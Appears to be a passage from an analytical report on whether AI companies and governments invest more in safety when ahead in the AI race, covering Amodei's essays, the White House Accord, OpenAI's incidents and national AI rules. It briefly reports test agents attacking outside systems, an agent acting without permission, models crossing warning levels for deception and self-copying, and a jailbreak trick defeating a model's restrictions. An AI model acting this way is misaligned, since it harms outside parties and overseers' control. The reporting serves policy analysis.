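Staff went further in public than their employers did. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because people at several companies signed it, the letter is evidence that concern had spread across the industry, but not that staff at the leading company cared more.

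Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call by the following Monday. The essay proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

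Amodei also says that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight". If he is right, developers have a reason to do more safety research later, regardless of their lead or wealth. His view also conflicts with Gan's model, in which early safety research does the most good because it protects every later system. Both could be partly right, because research on weak models might be cheap and useful for some problems and nearly useless for others.

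On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable systems. By then outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. The speed limit would require a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law might set this at 60 to 90 days, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already holds itself to 14 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei suggests for all companies. The race models predict a gap of this kind, because a company that slows down alone bears the full disadvantage of the delay but removes only part of the danger.

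### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up a board committee to review the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open whether these steps will become law.

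Leaders and followers signed the same accord, so it does not distinguish between them. It is also not good evidence of new effort, because the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues note. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to stifle AI and added that "we're leading by a lot". A lead can make restraint easier, but Trump mentioned this one while arguing against restrictions.

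### Whether the calls protect incumbents

Critics argue that leading companies want safety rules because rules would hold back their competitors. According to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, the largest companies can absorb the cost of complying with rules they helped write, but smaller ones may not be able to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller companies had already complained in August that the government was keeping its new voluntary framework for frontier models private. People outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's November proposals, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

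If the critics are right, a company would call for more safety when it takes the lead, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would do so to keep that lead, because its rivals' safety costs would rise by more than its own. An observer who counted such calls as safety effort would mistake a change in commercial strategy for a safety Kuznets curve.

The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. An audit that costs $50 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Such a rule favours the incumbent unless small developers are exempt. The effect of a limit on the pace of development depends on which companies it covers. Suppose Alder is nine months ahead of Birch, and a law halves the pace of whichever company is at the frontier. Birch, still at full speed, catches up with Alder in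 18 months. But if the law halves both companies' pace, Birch needs 18 months instead of nine just to reach Alder's present level, and Alder's position is more secure than before.

Amodei acknowledges that advocating regulation has led people to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to control. He replies that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit, and that it has accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He also aims his proposals at frontier companies, which should spare most small firms. However, he says coordinated pacing would have the advantage of giving developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could quote this as an admission that the proposals protect the leading companies, though a supporter could reply that no company will agree to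 a slowdown that makes it lose its position, so any workable agreement has to roughly preserve the current ranking.

Motives are hard to settle from essays, but timing helps somewhat. Amodei worked on AI risk long before Anthropic had a lead to protect, which counts against pure opportunism. He published his second essay shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains that legislation had become more likely by then. Publishing at that point would make sense whether he sincerely wanted good rules or wanted rules that favoured Anthropic.

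What companies give up for safety is better evidence than what they advocate. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by using outside evaluators and some time by observing a 14-day wait. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not leave it short of money. Neither company has published how much its total spending on safety changed.

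### After the security incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems, and other companies disclosed similar but less severe incidents. If accidents lead companies to put more effort into safety, OpenAI should have become more careful soon afterwards, whether or not it was ahead of its competitors.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more work on alignment. OpenAI also paused some training of its most advanced models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). A week later, OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside an investigation by METR. On 28 September, OpenAI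 halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and in November it introduced a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

The 20 percent monitoring overhead is the clearest measure of safety effort at any leading company. If a task takes 100 units of computing power, monitoring takes about another 20, or a sixth of the total. This overhead is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023 for research on controlling future systems. Monitoring protects against the company's existing models, and a company with misbehaving agents also needs it for ordinary commercial reasons.

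Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was already rich then and, judging by released models, at or near the front, but neither its wealth nor its position had made it act on the warnings. This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's history that an accident can prompt a company to act on safety when money and a lead have not.

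OpenAI attributed its new safeguards both to the incident and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting that framework. A more capable model would have needed more safeguards even without the incident. Because the incident and the evidence about Astra came within a few weeks of each other, we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed.

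Anthropic offers a partial comparison, because it had the same news about OpenAI's agents but had suffered only milder incidents of its own. In August it saw no need to pause training. In September Amodei cited OpenAI's incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them. Anthropic then brought in outside evaluators. So the incident probably affected both companies, but OpenAI, which had caused it, made larger and faster changes. Similarly, during the Moon race the Soviet Union became more careful after its own fatal accident but not after NASA's.

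Accidents do not reliably make companies more careful, either. xAI's chatbot produced harmful images on a large scale, including images of minors, and xAI still received a failing grade for current harms in the Summer 2026 index. Alibaba had an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, and a reviewer credited the company with having "properly addressed" the problem. Both companies were seven or eight months behind OpenAI, so their position cannot explain why they responded so differently.

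## Comparing governments: safety spending and rules in leading and following countries

Governments invest in safety by paying for tests and research and by making rules that developers have to follow. If the position version of the hypothesis applies to countries, the United States should do more of both than China, Britain or the European Union, because it is ahead of all three.

### How far ahead the United States is

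Between 2023 and the end of 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability scale. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

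The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking, completing an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Chinese models had been catching up even in hacking. Import AI (2026) reports British government tests in which two earlier Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat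 as models may fall behind* (2026) of a gap of up to nine months.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. A gap of a few percent can represent months of progress. In June 2026, Alibaba's best model scored only 5 percent below OpenAI's on Epoch AI's scale but was about seven months behind.

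The American lead in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. America's Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that it will stay far behind until at least 2028.

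Britain and the European Union are behind the United States and China in AI. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) shows 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, six from Europe and two from Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025.

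The United States is therefore slightly ahead in AI models and far ahead in the chips needed to build them. In most of the race models, a seven-month lead would not make a country much more careful. The lead in chips should make caution easier, because China would struggle to overtake quickly if American companies slowed down.

### American policy under the same lead

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and the United States launched an AI Safety Institute the next month. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. That June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies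 Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The center also tests Chinese models and tracks international competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

The country's position cannot explain this reversal, because the United States was ahead both when it set up the institute and when it changed the institute's mission. The change of president is a much better explanation. The Republican Party had promised to revoke Biden's order six months before Trump did so. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with its R1 model, which may have made the American lead look smaller, but it released R1 on the same day as the revocation, so the model is unlikely to have prompted it. The reversal also counts against the wealth version, since neither the country nor its AI industry had become poorer.

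The centre still does safety work under its new name. With its British counterpart, it published hacking tests of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. But it has little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, less than a large AI company spends in a day.

American policy became somewhat stricter again in 2026. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and the White House signed its voluntary accord with AI companies in September, two months after Kimi K3 had made the American lead look smaller. The position version predicts less caution when a country's lead appears to shrink, but the summer's security incidents had given the government another reason to act.

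Some American rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. There is no equivalent federal law.

### China's rules on content and on catastrophe

China's first binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, two years before the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to assess the chatbot's security and register it with the internet regulator. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. China regulated AI even though it was behind the United States throughout this period.

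However, most of these rules concern what a chatbot may say. The technical standard for the security assessments, published in February 2024, lists 31 risks. Eight involve content that the government bans, such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine involve discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and accuracy. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that it ought to refuse. The list does not include the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, or that it will escape its developer's control.

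The regulator also softened the 2023 rules before they took effect. The draft required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The final version also exempts models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. This exemption makes sense for controlling what the public reads, but it doesn't cover harm a model causes inside the company.

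China deals with catastrophic risk mainly through voluntary documents. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses the risks that AI could be used to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of AI. A second version a year later went further on loss of control and on the dangers of open-weight models. The framework recommends precautions but sets no penalties.

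In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed joint commitments to have safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about the results. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, reported tests of Chinese and Western models for severe risks such as hacking, deception and self-copying. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", although some reasoning models crossed its lower warning level for deception or self-copying.

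The companies' own record is weaker, as their low scores in the AI Safety Index suggest. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its restrictions, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre has an interest in making American models look good, since its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. But the joint test with Britain also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That test did not compare safeguards between countries, because the testers had switched them off in the American models.

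China has therefore acted early on the risks that most worry its government and much more slowly on catastrophic ones. As with smoke and carbon dioxide, the difference may depend on who is harmed. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party threatens the government that writes the rules, while an AI catastrophe would harm people everywhere. This explanation could hold even if China were not behind.

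China's government may also see less need for rules on superintelligence because it is less focused on building such systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, China's shortage of binding rules on catastrophic risk is poor evidence that it is skimping on safety to catch up.

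The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nearest equivalent to the British and American institutes, is a network of existing universities and research bodies. It has no published budget, so comparing spending cannot settle the question.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain had almost no chance of leading the AI race when it announced £100 million in 2023 for the body that became its AI Safety Institute. By 2025, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million (roughly $85 million) a year. That budget is more than eight times what Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024, and more than 60 times as much relative to national income. The comparison leaves out spending by other agencies, such as the US Department of Energy, which tests AI for nuclear risks, but that spending is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

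Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, says it tests models before their release and has given more than £15 million in research grants. By early 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department that runs it. Kraus notes that the new name came with a decision not to work on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed the institute's remit but left its work on severe risks in place. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and the government has repeatedly delayed an AI bill.

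The European Union has instead passed a law, the AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice written for the Act lists the main risks as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

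In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. It proposed no delay to the duties for the most capable models, though companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Kraus describes a wider retreat, in which the Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for AI harms and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act.

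| Government | Position | Main safety body | Rules on severe risks from the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First | CAISI; up to $10 million in 2024 | State laws, but no federal one |
| China | Usually put 4 to 9 months behind | A network with no published budget | Voluntary framework and company commitments |
| European Union | Far behind | AI Office; more than 125 staff, with many other duties | Binding since August 2025 |
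| Britain | Far behind, apart from Google DeepMind | AI Security Institute; about £66 million a year | No general AI law |

Britain and the European Union are counterexamples to the simplest claim, that only leaders invest in safety. But both have less to lose by being careful, since a British test or a European reporting rule mostly slows American companies, while everyone shares the benefits of a safer model. Dafoe's account of competitive pressure predicts their caution, because an actor far behind gains little by cutting corners. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how a follower with a real chance of winning would behave.

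France shows how a follower can turn against binding rules when it begins to think it can compete. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. The French company Mistral then raised €105 million. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and argued for self-regulation, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral".

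This is some of the best evidence for the position version at the level of governments, because France stayed behind while its hopes of catching up grew. But other things changed too, since ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue and companies much richer than Mistral were lobbying against the rules. France also lost the argument, and the final Act included binding duties for general-purpose models. France had less influence because most other EU members had no AI company to protect.

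### The race as a reason for lighter rules

American officials often say both that the United States is ahead and that it must not slow down. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump said in September 2026, "We are leading China, and all others". Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect other examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The White House named its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for less regulation. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI not doing what people intend.

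The position version predicts the opposite for a secure leader, but this behavior fits what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a leader with a narrow lead and high enmity. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe would want an enormous lead before slowing down.

The officials may also be using the race to justify a policy they would want anyway. Kraus says the Trump administration was also motivated by a suspicion that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing politics and by hostility to foreign rules that cost American companies money. The industry has its own reasons to cite the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But in 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, even though supporters said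 the ban was needed to beat China.

Critics first answer that nobody can win an AI race. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing and that knowledge about it leaks quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. This helped DeepSeek move faster, and it had a similar model four months later.

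Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as the lead in building machines that make the most advanced chips, which takes rare manufacturing skills as well as ideas. They doubt that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one, because research usually brings diminishing returns and the leader would still need chips and electricity. Their article appeared in May 2026, a few months before Amodei described AI as speeding up its own development. If that acceleration continues, a lead of seven months could matter much more than it did in 2024.

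Abiri objects on different grounds, arguing that the case for deregulation assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down, and that greater speed makes the country safer. Abiri challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch AI finds no steady decline in the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. Abiri challenges the second assumption with a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Their finding is a reasonable guide to the effects of requiring incident reports or safety tests, which take little time compared with building a model, but a poor guide to the effects of a six-month pause.

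The claim that leads disappear quickly can also support the officials. If the United States is only seven months ahead, a six-month pause would use up most of its lead. The critics' best reply is that most safety rules would slow developers far less than a pause, so a government can reject a pause and still require tests. Arbel and Tokson make this point when they call for AI to undergo the same cost-benefit analysis as drugs, chemicals and cars.

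They also argue that talk of a race can start one. If each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent, both will speed up, even if neither wanted to race. Rendall and colleagues add that this could provoke China into pursuing superintelligence when it might not have otherwise. Belief in a close race would then reduce safety in both countries, just as the false belief in a Soviet missile lead drove the United States to build missiles in the 1950s.

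### Whether risky work moves to laxer countries

There is little sign yet that strict AI rules have pushed dangerous work abroad, as the pollution haven hypothesis suggests they might. Most AI computing power is in the United States, which has light federal rules but also most of the money, chips and leading companies. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These differences are too large for safety rules to be the main cause.

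The AI Act also gives companies less reason to relocate than pollution rules give factories. It covers any model sold in the European Union, wherever the developer trained it, so a company can avoid the law only by giving up European customers. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he soon took this back, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code and has barred European companies from using some of its open-weight models directly.

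However, a country that tests its own models carefully is still exposed to dangerous models released for download in another country. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 for download, and anyone with enough computing power can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Unlike factory pollution, which mostly stays near its source, a badly protected model can reach every country within a day.

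The strongest evidence that people get around national rules on AI is chip smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Safety rules have not yet been burdensome enough to create a similar incentive for evasion, but a strict limit on the speed of AI development in one country could create one.

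### Four governments and no change of leader

Four governments are too few to establish a curve. Even if their safety effort rose or fell exactly in line with their positions, two of the 24 possible rankings would fit that closely, so the match would occur by chance 8 percent of the time and fail the test applied to the nine AI companies. Their ranking on safety effort also depends on the measure, with Britain first for money spent on testing and the European Union first for binding rules.

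The four are not independent of one another either. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". The group's code of conduct from two years earlier had covered biological threats and models that copy themselves. Kraus attributes the change partly to Trump's influence on other governments and partly to lobbying and fear of falling behind. When one country's election changes policy in several others, counting each as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. Wagner made the same complaint about countries that share recessions and oil prices.

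No country has gained or lost the lead since 2023, so nobody can compare a government's behaviour before and after such a change. American policy became looser in 2025 and somewhat stricter in 2026 while the United States stayed in the lead. Something other than rank caused those changes, but they cannot show what the United States would do if it fell behind, or what China would do if it took the lead.
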